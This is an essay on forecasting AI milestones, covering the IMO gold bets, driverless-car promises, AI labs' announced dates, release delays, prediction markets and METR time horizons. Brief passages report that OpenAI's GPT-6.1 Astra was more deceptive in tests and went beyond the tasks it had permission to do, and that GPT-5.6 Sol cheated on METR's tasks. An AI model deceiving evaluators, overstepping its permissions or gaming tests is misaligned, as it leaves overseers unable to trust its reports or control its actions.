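|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| 40% | 20% | 8% | 20% |
| 10% | 80% | 8% | 80% |

In 2021, three people could each have held one of these views and found nothing to disagree about. If DeepMind had then announced an olympiad project, one of them would barely have changed their forecast and another would have expected gold.

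The split also determines whether the attempt or its success is more surprising. The middle and bottom rows both give an overall probability of 8%. In the middle row, an attempt has a 40% chance of happening and a 20% chance of succeeding if it does, so the success is the bigger surprise. In the bottom row, those chances are 10% and 80%, so nearly all the surprise is that somebody tried.

The forecast also has to cover several contests, since a laboratory that fails one summer can try again the next. Christiano pointed out that four contests gave an AI four chances to meet an easy set of problems. A system with a 10% chance each year would have a 34% chance of at least one gold in four years if the results were independent. The results are not fully independent, because a system that is too weak one year may still be too weak the next.

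### Silver in 2024

By 2024 Google DeepMind was clearly trying for gold. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two of its systems, which together solved four of that year's six problems. AlphaProof combined a language model with the learning method behind DeepMind's earlier game-playing programs. It searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem.

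They scored 28 points, one short of the gold threshold. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, graded the solutions under the olympiad's rules, but their grading was not official certification.

The result was further from meeting the terms of Christiano's bet than the one-point gap suggests. He allowed no partial credit, so the systems needed a complete fifth solution. They also took up to three days on some problems, which was longer than he allowed. His terms did allow people to translate the problems into formal language, as they had done here.

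AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five human contestants managed. Even without a time limit, though, this would not have counted as solving the hardest problem. Christiano's rule was to use problem 3 instead if it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as happened in 2024, and AlphaProof failed problem 3. The rule looks well chosen, since Epoch AI found that AlphaProof had solved problem 6 through a long, tedious case-by-case analysis that no human would want to write.

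DeepMind's credits suggest a large effort. They list more than 40 people for AlphaProof alone, including past contributors and specialists in Lean, while Brundage estimated AlphaGo's team at 15 to 20. Aja Huang and David Silver worked on both systems. As with AlphaGo, the list doesn't show how much time each person spent. DeepMind had come within a point of gold, which gave it an obvious reason to try again, much as Christiano had imagined.

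Forecasters still weren't sure that anyone would try. The Manifold market fell from 69% shortly after the silver result to 45% just before the 2025 contest. One commenter there decided not to bet because it was so uncertain whether the organisers would choose problems that were hard for AI and whether the top companies would invest much in this benchmark.

Epoch AI separated the question of whether a developer would try from whether it would succeed more clearly than anyone else. Just before the contest, its analyst gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google published a result. But Google had said little about AlphaProof for a year, and might have lost interest or found further progress too expensive. Suppose there was a 60% chance that Google would enter AlphaProof and publish the result. The overall chance of an AlphaProof gold would then be 42%, even though success was likely if Google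 tried.

### Gold in 2025

Google entered a different system, a version of its language model Gemini. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that it solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, just enough for gold. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the 4.5-hour limit. Epoch AI's 70% forecast therefore cannot be scored, though the company Harmonic solved the same five problems with a system that writes formal proofs, as AlphaProof does.

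OpenAI also reported 35 points. It announced its result straight after the closing ceremony, while Google waited until the following Monday, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. The two results differed mainly in who graded them.

| | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 35 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| Graders | IMO coordinators, using the criteria for students | Three former medallists, who had to agree |
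| Working conditions | Google's own account | OpenAI's own account |

Google's score is official because the IMO confirmed that its answers were complete and correct. The IMO did not check the model or how Google had run it, including whether it kept to the time limit. The account of OpenAI's grading comes from a statement by its researcher Alexander Wei in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reports that Wei also said the model had worked without tools or internet access. Outsiders could at least read both companies' proofs.

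Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky had won the bet. But neither model had been released, so these results did not meet the Grand Challenge's open-source condition. In a copy from early 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for an open-source gold was April 2026.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, gold | 16% | Yes | 0.71 |
| Tournament experts, gold | 8.6% | Yes | 0.84 |
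| Christiano, gold | 8% | Yes | 0.85 |
| Tournament superforecasters, gold | 2.3% | Yes | 0.95 |
| Christiano, hardest problem | 4% | No | 0.002 |

Every forecast of gold in the table did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. Christiano's forecast for the hardest problem did much better. In 2025 that was problem 6, in combinatorics, and no AI system earned even partial credit on it. His view that machines would fail at hard combinatorics held up, but AI systems did not need to solve that problem to win gold.

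Epoch AI's analyst had a similar problem with the wording of his forecast. He had given a 5% chance to a language model solving problem 3 or 6, or finding a qualitatively creative solution. Both companies' models solved problem 3, so the event literally happened. But problem 3 was much easier than usual that year, and the analyst saw no sign of the creativity he had in mind.

### Were the problems unusually easy?

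Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals revealed little new ability. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. A normal olympiad has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025, for only the second time since 2000, five problems were rated 25 or below. The sixth was rated 50, a level Chen calls "brutal". In May, Gemini had already solved a problem rated 30 from an American contest.

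Luck therefore helped, but perhaps less than the ratings suggest. Human contestants also found the five problems manageable, which raised the gold threshold to 35 points. A system therefore needed five complete solutions in 2025, with a single submission for each, whereas four complete solutions and one extra point would have won gold in 2024. Epoch AI accepts that this reliability was a real accomplishment.

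### Did forecasters misjudge effort or difficulty?

In a comment on Manifold before the 2025 contest, Christiano said that he had probably overestimated the difficulty of a subject he knew well. Yudkowsky had also picked the question on which they disagreed most, so it was likely to be one of Christiano's worst forecasts. But Christiano thought his forecast looked too low mainly because public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. If so, his 8% was not unreasonable, because a forecaster who expects gold only if progress is in the fastest tenth of cases should give it roughly that probability.

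His explanation does not account for why progress was so fast. Wei's own record suggests that people underestimated the pace of AI progress in mathematics as well as the chance of an olympiad project. In 2021 his doctoral adviser asked him to forecast AI performance in July 2025 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. He predicted 30% and thought everyone else was too optimistic. That month he announced an olympiad gold. Testing a model on MATH takes no special project, so doubts about whether anyone would try cannot explain his low forecast. The tournament's superforecasters made a similar mistake, giving only a 9.3% chance to the MATH score that AI systems reached.

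However, scores on MATH also depend on how much companies spend on language models, and the tournament's forecasters badly underestimated that too. Hadshar reports that the median estimate for the most expensive AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. Some forecasters argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million for years and that money might become harder to raise. One suggested that researchers had merely been showing off and that companies would soon spend more sensibly. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in 2025, cost $500 million to train, about 14 times the superforecasters' figure.

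A forecaster in 2022 could therefore have been right to doubt that companies would spend heavily on theorem proving, and still have failed to foresee how AI would reach gold. OpenAI's Wei said the company had reached this level "not via narrow, task-specific methodology". If that is accurate, much of the necessary effort went into a general-purpose model, and the forecast has to include the chance of success without a dedicated project. If, as before, there is a 40% chance of a project and a project has a 20% chance of success, and general-purpose models have a 10% chance of winning gold without one, the total is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 14%.

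Google's preparation was more specialised. Luong and Lockhart say the team trained Gemini further on theorem-proving data, gave it access to good solutions to other problems and added hints on how to approach olympiad questions. But models that were already public were not far behind. When the testing project MathArena gave them the 2025 problems, the best one solved the problem rated 25 in at least one of four attempts and earned substantial partial credit on two others. It used extra computation to compare 32 candidate solutions for each attempt. A professor at UCLA claimed to get all five solutions from the same public model without further training, though nobody had independently verified this when Epoch AI reported it.

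Forecasters probably misjudged both effort and difficulty, and their biggest mistake about effort probably concerned spending on AI in general. A cleaner test would be to run the methods of 2022 with the computing budgets of 2025, much as Brundage suggested running older Go programs on AlphaGo's hardware. Winning gold would mean that forecasters had mainly underestimated effort, while failure would mean that new techniques had made the problems easier than they expected. Future tournaments could also have forecasters estimate the chance of an attempt and the chance of success separately, which would show which estimate was wrong.

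## Dates announced by developers: driverless cars and AI laboratories

Olympiad forecasters had to guess whether a laboratory would make a serious attempt. Sometimes a developer publicly announces what it will build and when. The forecaster must then decide how far to trust the date, since the developer chose it knowing that investors, customers and rivals would see it. Driverless cars are a good test of such announcements, because several companies announced dates between 2015 and 2020 and all of those dates have passed.

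### Promises and outcomes

In most of these promises, the milestone was a car that carries passengers with no human ready to take over.

| Developer | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google (its project became Waymo in 2016) | In 2015 the project's head said he was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence in four and a half years | Waymo opened rides without a safety driver to the public in October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area |
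| Tesla | In October 2016 Elon Musk promised a hands-off drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla made no such drive by then |
| Tesla | In April 2019 Musk predicted over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
| Ford | In August 2016 it promised a mass-produced driverless car for ride services in 2021 | Its driverless-car partner, Argo AI, closed in October 2022 |
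| General Motors | In November 2017 it planned a driverless taxi service in large cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in February 2022, and GM stopped funding them in December 2024 |
| Waymo | In early 2018 it promised a driverless taxi service that year | The service began in December 2018 with safety drivers, and dropped them for the public in October 2020 |

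None of the six promises came true on time. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, as in the earlier example of the five wars, gives a similar promise a one-in-eight chance of being kept on time. That estimate may be a little low, because people remember famous failures better than quiet successes, and because every company overestimated the same technology, so the six cases are not independent.

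The delays varied much more than the promises did. GM promised to take about two years and took about four, while Waymo promised to take less than one and took nearly three. Doubling or tripling the announced wait would have worked well for both companies, but no multiple would have worked for Ford, because it gave up.

The planning fallacy probably explains part of the delay, but the companies also had reasons to announce early dates. Tesla began selling its Full Self-Driving option in the same month that Musk promised the coast-to-coast drive. In 2018 SoftBank agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise, with $1.35 billion payable only when the cars were ready for commercial use. An ambitious date can help a company win such a deal, though the condition also gave GM a reason to get the cars ready sooner.

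### Miles between interventions

California requires companies that test driverless cars to report every disengagement, meaning each time the self-driving system hands over control or the test driver takes it. These reports gave forecasters a capability trend to compare with the dates developers had announced. Waymo (2017) reported that its rate of safety-related disengagements fell from 0.8 per 1,000 miles in 2015 to 0.2 in 2016, or from one every 1,250 miles to one every 5,000. For 2018, Waymo (2019) reported one every 11,017 miles, about half the previous year's rate.

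American drivers have roughly one reported crash every 500,000 miles and cause one death every 100 million. The table starts from Waymo's 2018 figure and extends it at several rates. The last row uses a 2019 estimate by Edwin Olson, head of the driverless-shuttle company May Mobility, that the distance between disengagements was doubling about every 16 months. He concluded that driverless cars would match human safety around 2035.

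| Period used | Doubling time | One disengagement per 500,000 miles | One per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2016 | 6 months | 2021 | 2025 |
| 2015 to 2018 | 11 months | 2023 | 2031 |
| Olson's rate | 16 months | 2025 | 2036 |
| 2016 to 2018 | 21 months | 2028 | 2041 |

As with Go, the choice of period changes the projected date by many years. But even the fastest rate, which comes from a single year of rapid improvement, does not support a forecast of a large driverless service in 2019. An outsider with this table should have distrusted most of the promises.

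The extrapolations, by contrast, gave dates that were too late. Waymo began offering paid rides with nobody at the wheel in 2020, earlier than any date in the table, and by early 2026 it was providing hundreds of thousands of them a week in several American cities. A company can remove the driver before disengagements fall to the human crash rate, because most disengagements would not have ended in a crash. Waymo could also choose the streets and the weather, and have remote staff advise the car's software in difficult situations. A car that people can buy and leave to drive itself anywhere is much harder to achieve, and no company had sold one by early 2026. Olson's date may still turn out about right for that milestone.

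### What the intervention data leave out

Disengagements are only an indicator of safe driving, and their number can change when safety doesn't. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called the statistic messy because teams report different things and some disengagements matter far more than others. A company that tests on harder streets or tells its drivers to take over early can look less safe than a more careless rival.

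Disengagement rates can depend on a company's testing procedures as well as on how well its cars drive. According to VentureBeat, Cruise drove 7,635 miles per disengagement in the first half of 2019 and 20,110 in the second half. Cruise attributed this 2.6-fold improvement to both upgrades and new testing procedures, so nobody outside the company could tell how much of it came from better driving.

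As the cars improve, there are fewer disengagements to count. The chip designer EnSilica's *Want to see how fast autonomous vehicle ASICs have improved* reports that Cruise later drove 863,111 miles with nine disengagements, or about one every 96,000 miles. With only nine, the 95% confidence interval for the average distance between disengagements is about 50,000 to 210,000 miles. Eight of the nine were meant to prevent accidents that other road users would have caused, so they reveal little about the car's own mistakes.

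The data were more useful for comparing companies than for predicting dates. In early 2019 Robohub wrote that only Waymo and Cruise had numbers suggesting real capability, with Zoox some way behind. All three later carried members of the public without a driver. Musk's predictions were much bolder than Waymo's, but Tesla reported almost no autonomous test miles in California in those years.

However, extrapolating Cruise's disengagement rate would also have misled a forecaster into expecting the company to keep expanding. Its cars went from 5,205 miles per disengagement in 2018 to about 96,000 in 2022, doubling roughly every 11 months. But in October 2023, one of them dragged a pedestrian who had been hit by another vehicle. California suspended Cruise's permits, and GM ended the project 14 months later.

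### OpenAI's automated research intern

AI laboratories also announce dates. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, reported that OpenAI was aiming for an "intern-level research assistant" by September 2026 and a system able to handle entire research projects by 2028. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called these internal goals the company used to plan its work, and added that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them." Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that quotes him, points out that it is unclear how much the dates were predictions rather than ambitions.

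An internal goal is useful to a forecaster mainly as evidence of effort. AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026) cites a report in *MIT Technology Review* that OpenAI had redirected its research resources towards the project. That makes a serious attempt almost certain, but it raises the chance of success by less, because the goal may be too hard even if the company commits all its resources to it.

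On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said the company had met the first target "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI itself had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded the result.

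OpenAI's figures leave little doubt that its researchers rely heavily on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. By mid-August the median researcher was using over $600 of AI computation a day at public prices, up from modest use in January. The agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But these figures measure use, and a company can spend a lot on an assistant that saves little time. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but OpenAI acknowledged that its supply of computing power had grown too.

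The success rates are closer to what the target requires. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and found that success had generally risen between January and July. However, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. That fits OpenAI's definition, which allows human direction, but would not fit one that required the system to work alone for a few days.

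OpenAI set a target for September 2026 but gave no exact test for whether it had been met. A forecaster in 2025 should therefore have given a higher probability to OpenAI declaring success by then than to outside researchers confirming it. If OpenAI had published a set of research tasks and a pass mark in October 2025, and let outsiders run the test, the two probabilities would have been nearly the same.

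### Anthropic and powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic's prediction was much more ambitious. In recommendations to the US government in March 2025, it wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and able to work on their own for days or weeks. Redwood Research found that the wording varied. The formal submission said only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", while a 2024 essay by the chief executive, Dario Amodei, allowed that it might take much longer. Depending on the wording, the company was giving powerful AI on that schedule a probability of perhaps 25% or well over 50%.

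In late 2025 Redwood Research tried to make the prediction testable. It interpreted "powerful AI" as AI that could do virtually all AI research without human help, do the remote scientific research of a typical company or laboratory in most fields, and automate the vast majority of remote office jobs. The prediction would be false if AI obviously could not do any of these by the start of July 2027. Redwood Research assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, and itself estimated about 6%.

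It then worked backwards from March 2027 to find what should happen before then if Anthropic was right and progress was fairly smooth. In June 2026, AI would make Anthropic's research engineers almost three times as productive and would usually complete tasks that take an employee two weeks. By September it would usually complete engineering tasks that take many months, and by December it would fully automate research engineering. Redwood Research itself forecast that in December 2026 AI would make engineers 1.75 times as productive and succeed at tasks that take nearly a day.

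These intermediate dates are useful because they let people check the forecasts before July 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that humans had intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. This fits Redwood Research's forecast far better than the schedule Redwood constructed for Anthropic. The comparison is rough because OpenAI is a different company and did not measure quite the same thing.

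Redwood Research argued mainly that several trends pointed to a later date than Anthropic's. One was the length of software task that AI can complete half the time, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. Extrapolating that trend gave 16 hours by the end of 2026. METR reported a model at or above that level in May, so progress on this measure was faster than the extrapolation. But Redwood Research had also expected AI to perform much worse on the messier work inside a company than on METR's tasks, which are easy to check. If that gap is real, faster progress on METR's tasks is weaker support for Anthropic's date.

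An earlier forecast by Amodei, from March 2025, is easier to assess. He expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research believed this had not come true, though it called the situation complicated. It also doubted that the share of code written by AI was a very meaningful measure. Anthropic's employees estimated that AI was speeding them up by only 20% to 40%, although it was probably writing most of the code they committed. A company could therefore meet a target for the share of code written by AI long before AI did most of the work.

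If powerful AI does not arrive by July 2027, the result will favour Redwood Research's 6% forecast over a 50% forecast by a factor of about 1.9 (0.94 / 0.5). If it does arrive, the result will favour Anthropic by a factor of about 8 (0.5 / 0.06). One failed prediction at 50% is weak evidence against the forecaster, which is why Redwood Research wanted Anthropic to publish more predictions.

It is also unclear whether this prediction is Anthropic's average view or mainly Amodei's own. Redwood Research knew of nobody at the company except Amodei and Jack Clark, a co-founder, who expected powerful AI so soon. A forecaster who treats the statement as the combined judgement of everyone with access to Anthropic's unreleased models makes the mistake Allison warned about. The statement also appeared in advice to a government that Anthropic wanted to act quickly, though Amodei may well believe it.

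### GPT-6.1 Astra and the decision not to release

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that it was releasing the model to a limited set of organisations and that paying ChatGPT users would get access over the coming days. It planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but shelved that release in late September. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor in OpenAI's own tests and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

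Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI cancelled the launch even though the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. The model also carried on without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that was unsafe. Its persistence probably contributed to both the improvement and the unsafe behaviour. A forecaster could therefore have correctly predicted a more capable model by October and still have been wrong about its release.

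OpenAI kept working on the underlying model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was released on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks later than an October launch would have been. A delay of that length is barely noticeable in a trend that covers several years, but it changes the answer to any question about whether the model would be released by 31 October.

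### How prediction markets reacted

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. Several markets covered OpenAI's releases in 2026.

| Date | Event | Probability | Company news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 April | GPT-6 by 30 September | 77.5% | OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.5 |
| 25 April | GPT-6 by 30 September | 57% | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that week |
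| July | GPT-6 by 30 September | about 78% | |
| 14 August | Astra by 15 September | 40% | OpenAI had slowed the release a week earlier |
| 14 August | Astra by 30 September | 78% | |
| 19 August | Astra by 15 September | 59% | |
| 19 August | Astra by 30 September | 72% | |

The April prices come from Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?* (2026), those of 14 August from Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026), and those of July and 19 August from *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世* (2026), a news report by Taiwan's 商傳媒. The price may have fallen in April because traders made a simple inference from developers' routines, that a company that has just released one model is less likely to release a bigger one soon. The price had recovered by July.

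On 7 August OpenAI said it was slowing Astra's release because it could not rule out that the model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. The price of a release by 30 September hardly differed from July's, so traders seem to have expected a delay of weeks rather than months. Over the next five days they came to expect an earlier release, as the implied chance of one by 15 September rose from 40% to 59% and the chance of one in the second half of the month fell from 38% to 13%. If paying users got access within days of 3 September, as OpenAI promised, the 59% forecast has a Brier score of 0.17 and the 40% forecast 0.36.

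These markets were small. Only $13,473 had been traded on the 15 September contract by 14 August, so a few traders could have moved its price. On 5 September Polymarket's *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by...?* (2026) put the chance of a successor at 29% by 31 October and 74% by the end of the year. Total trading on that market was $1, so these prices were little more than opening guesses. They look good in hindsight because no successor came in October and GPT-6.2 came in November.

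Some movements in market odds probably reflect inside information. *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026) reports that the chance of GPT-5.5 appearing by 23 April rose from 64% to 93% in a week, after a leak from OpenAI's coding tool. According to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*, four accounts together made over $13,000 the previous December by betting that OpenAI would release a model by the 13th. They placed the bets within about a week of the release of GPT-5.2 on the 11th. If insiders are trading, the price becomes a better forecast but is no longer independent of the company's plans. Someone who knows about an October launch date and treats a rise in the odds as further evidence may be counting the same information twice. Inside knowledge of the October plan for GPT-6.1 would also have been misleading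 by the end of September.

### Why a release can miss a date that capability meets

Since a developer can't release an ability it does not have, for any deadline,

P(release) = P(capability exists) × P(release given that it exists).

If a laboratory has a 90% chance of having a suitable model by October, and a 50% chance of releasing it by then if it has one, the chance of a release by October is 45%. Extrapolation helps mostly with estimating the first probability. The second depends on testing, safeguards, the law, the cost of serving customers and what rivals are doing.

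The two factors are linked because more capable models can face stricter conditions. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model at the critical level, which requires stronger safeguards under OpenAI's rules. A forecaster could have extended the trend in cybersecurity scores to that threshold and expected extra work before release. This is one of the few cases where extrapolating capability helps to predict what a developer will do. The extra work did not take long, and OpenAI began releasing the model 27 days after first saying that Astra might have reached the critical level.

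Pauses in training also cause delays. After security incidents, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer and stopped training its most capable models again in September. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. Such pauses may hold back capability as well as release, though OpenAI's own data suggest that the effect on capability in August was much smaller than one would expect.

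In the week after 7 August, new restrictions cut the computing power for training models of Astra's class by 59.2%. The figures cover reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. OpenAI's researchers moved most of the spare capacity to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the cut. Astra-class models had therefore been using roughly a quarter of the total, which fell by only about 2%. So a pause on one model can delay its release by weeks while research elsewhere in the company continues almost as before. However, the figures cover only one week, and work on smaller models may contribute less to the next milestone.

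Companies that delay releasing a model also distort the trends that outsiders use. Public scores stay flat during the delay, then jump when the model is released, even if the company's private progress was steady. The published strength of Go programs jumped in this way when DeepMind revealed AlphaGo. A forecaster who mistakes the flat stretch for a slowdown will predict too late a date for the next milestone.

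### Believing a company and modelling its incentives

Forecasters can adopt a company's announced date as their forecast, or they can model the company by asking whether it would have announced that date even if it didn't expect to meet it. DeepMind's choice of March for the Lee Sedol match was informative to the extent that losing would have been embarrassing. Missing a date set years ahead is usually much less embarrassing. Musk kept announcing dates after missing earlier ones, and an executive may have left the company by the time a promised date arrives.

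A company can also declare success more easily when it controls the definition. Waymo had promised a driverless taxi service, and the service it launched in 2018 had a safety driver in the front seat. Someone who ignored the word "driverless" could have counted the launch as a success, but passengers could easily see the driver. Outsiders would find it much harder to see how often a researcher at OpenAI has to correct an agent.

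Bad news from a company usually deserves more weight than good news, because the company has less reason to invent bad news. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 shortly before its developer conference, where it has often presented new products, so the decision probably hurt the company. The decision may also have helped it, since a company under scrutiny for unsafe behaviour gains from appearing cautious. The August statement about Astra is more ambiguous, because warning that a model may be dangerously capable also advertises its capability.

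Companies may also disagree internally about whether to meet a date. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, on the weekend OpenAI described its faster research, Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to set mandatory safety rules. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Forecasters have to allow for the possibility that the company could meet that date but chooses not to.

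For illustration, say that system has a 35% chance of existing by March 2028 under a strict definition, and a 40% chance of falling short but being close enough to argue about. OpenAI would declare success 95% of the time if the system exists, and half the time if it is merely close. The chance of an announcement is then 0.35 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.5, or about 53%, well above the 35% chance that the system exists. An announcement would raise the chance that the system meets the strict definition to about 62%, though an outside test would change that estimate more than any statement from OpenAI.

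## Time horizons and the AI 2027 scenario

Redwood Research judged Anthropic's dates partly by METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI model can complete half the time. Many forecasts of advanced AI start from the trend in this measure. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*. It contains a set of forecasting models, which estimate when AI will reach certain milestones partly by extending METR's trend, and a month-by-month story about the decisions of an imaginary AI company.

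### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark as passed or failed. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful human times, or an estimate if there are none. Each AI model then attempts the tasks several times. METR (2026) gives the chance that a model completes a task of length *t* as

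P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The Elo formula has the same shape. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, has suggested thinking of a task's length as similar to a rating. A horizon that doubles at a steady pace is then like a chess program that gains the same number of Elo points every year.

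For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.6, which makes the curve very flat. The model should complete 40% of tasks that take 24 hours. Near the middle of the curve, an error of five percentage points in its success rate moves the 50% horizon by about 40%.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long a model works alone. AI systems usually finish much faster. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human times are closer to those of a new employee or freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project. The horizon also depends on the kind of work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen.

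METR plots the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fits an exponential curve. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. METR also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date, but the exponential fitted much better.

### A forecast for November 2025

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in late November, 273 days later. In its January table, METR (2026) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a time horizon of 60 minutes. A forecaster who expected the horizon to double every *T* days would have predicted 60 × 2^(273/*T*) minutes for Opus 4.5. The table below shows this prediction for four doubling times, including the four months that Kokotajlo (2026) adopted for the AI Futures Project's forecasts in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

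| Doubling time | Origin | Prediction for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's trend from 2019 to early 2025 | 150 minutes |
| 4.5 months | AI 2027's starting rate, April 2025 | 240 minutes |
| 4 months | Kokotajlo's estimate, April 2026 | 280 minutes |
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024, as of January 2026 | 510 minutes |

METR measured a time horizon of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729. The trend of doubling every seven months predicted less than half of that. A four-month doubling time matched the result well, but this was not a real test, because Kokotajlo estimated it afterwards from data that included Opus 4.5. AI 2027 deserves some credit for choosing its doubling time of 4.5 months beforehand. It applied that figure to the 80% horizon, which has grown at a similar pace.

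The measurement also changed. On METR's earlier set of 170 tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, with an interval of 110 to 1,268 that includes the 150 minutes predicted by the slow trend. METR's new set of 228 tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. A cut of that size would bring Opus 4.5 down to 256 minutes. The slow forecast was probably too low, but it is unclear by how much.

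One of the measure's main authors argued in METR's note on its limits that the long-run slope matters more than any single model's score. On the original trend, the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Getting there from 320 minutes in November 2025 takes about five doublings, which would end in autumn 2028 if each took seven months and in summer 2027 if each took four.

### Why the measure became unreliable in 2026

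METR can measure a model's time horizon only if it has enough tasks that the model fails. In January 2026, 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. None took longer than 30 hours. When Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, the confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that this result contributed a lot to the impression that progress was accelerating, although the acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

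With so few long tasks, the result depends heavily on how METR analyses the data. METR tried several reasonable alternatives for Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in the task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Using only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
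| Private tasks, adjusted for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Oddly, giving Opus 4.6 a perfect score on the shortest tasks lowers its time horizon. Its occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. All of these results fall within the published interval, and METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of method.

In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A month later, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some tasks. METR (2026) estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours if the cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. It did not consider any of these figures robust.

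Earlier parts of the trend may also be less regular than they look. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between 2023 and late 2024, which may explain part of the apparent acceleration in 2024 but can't explain the rapid growth since then.

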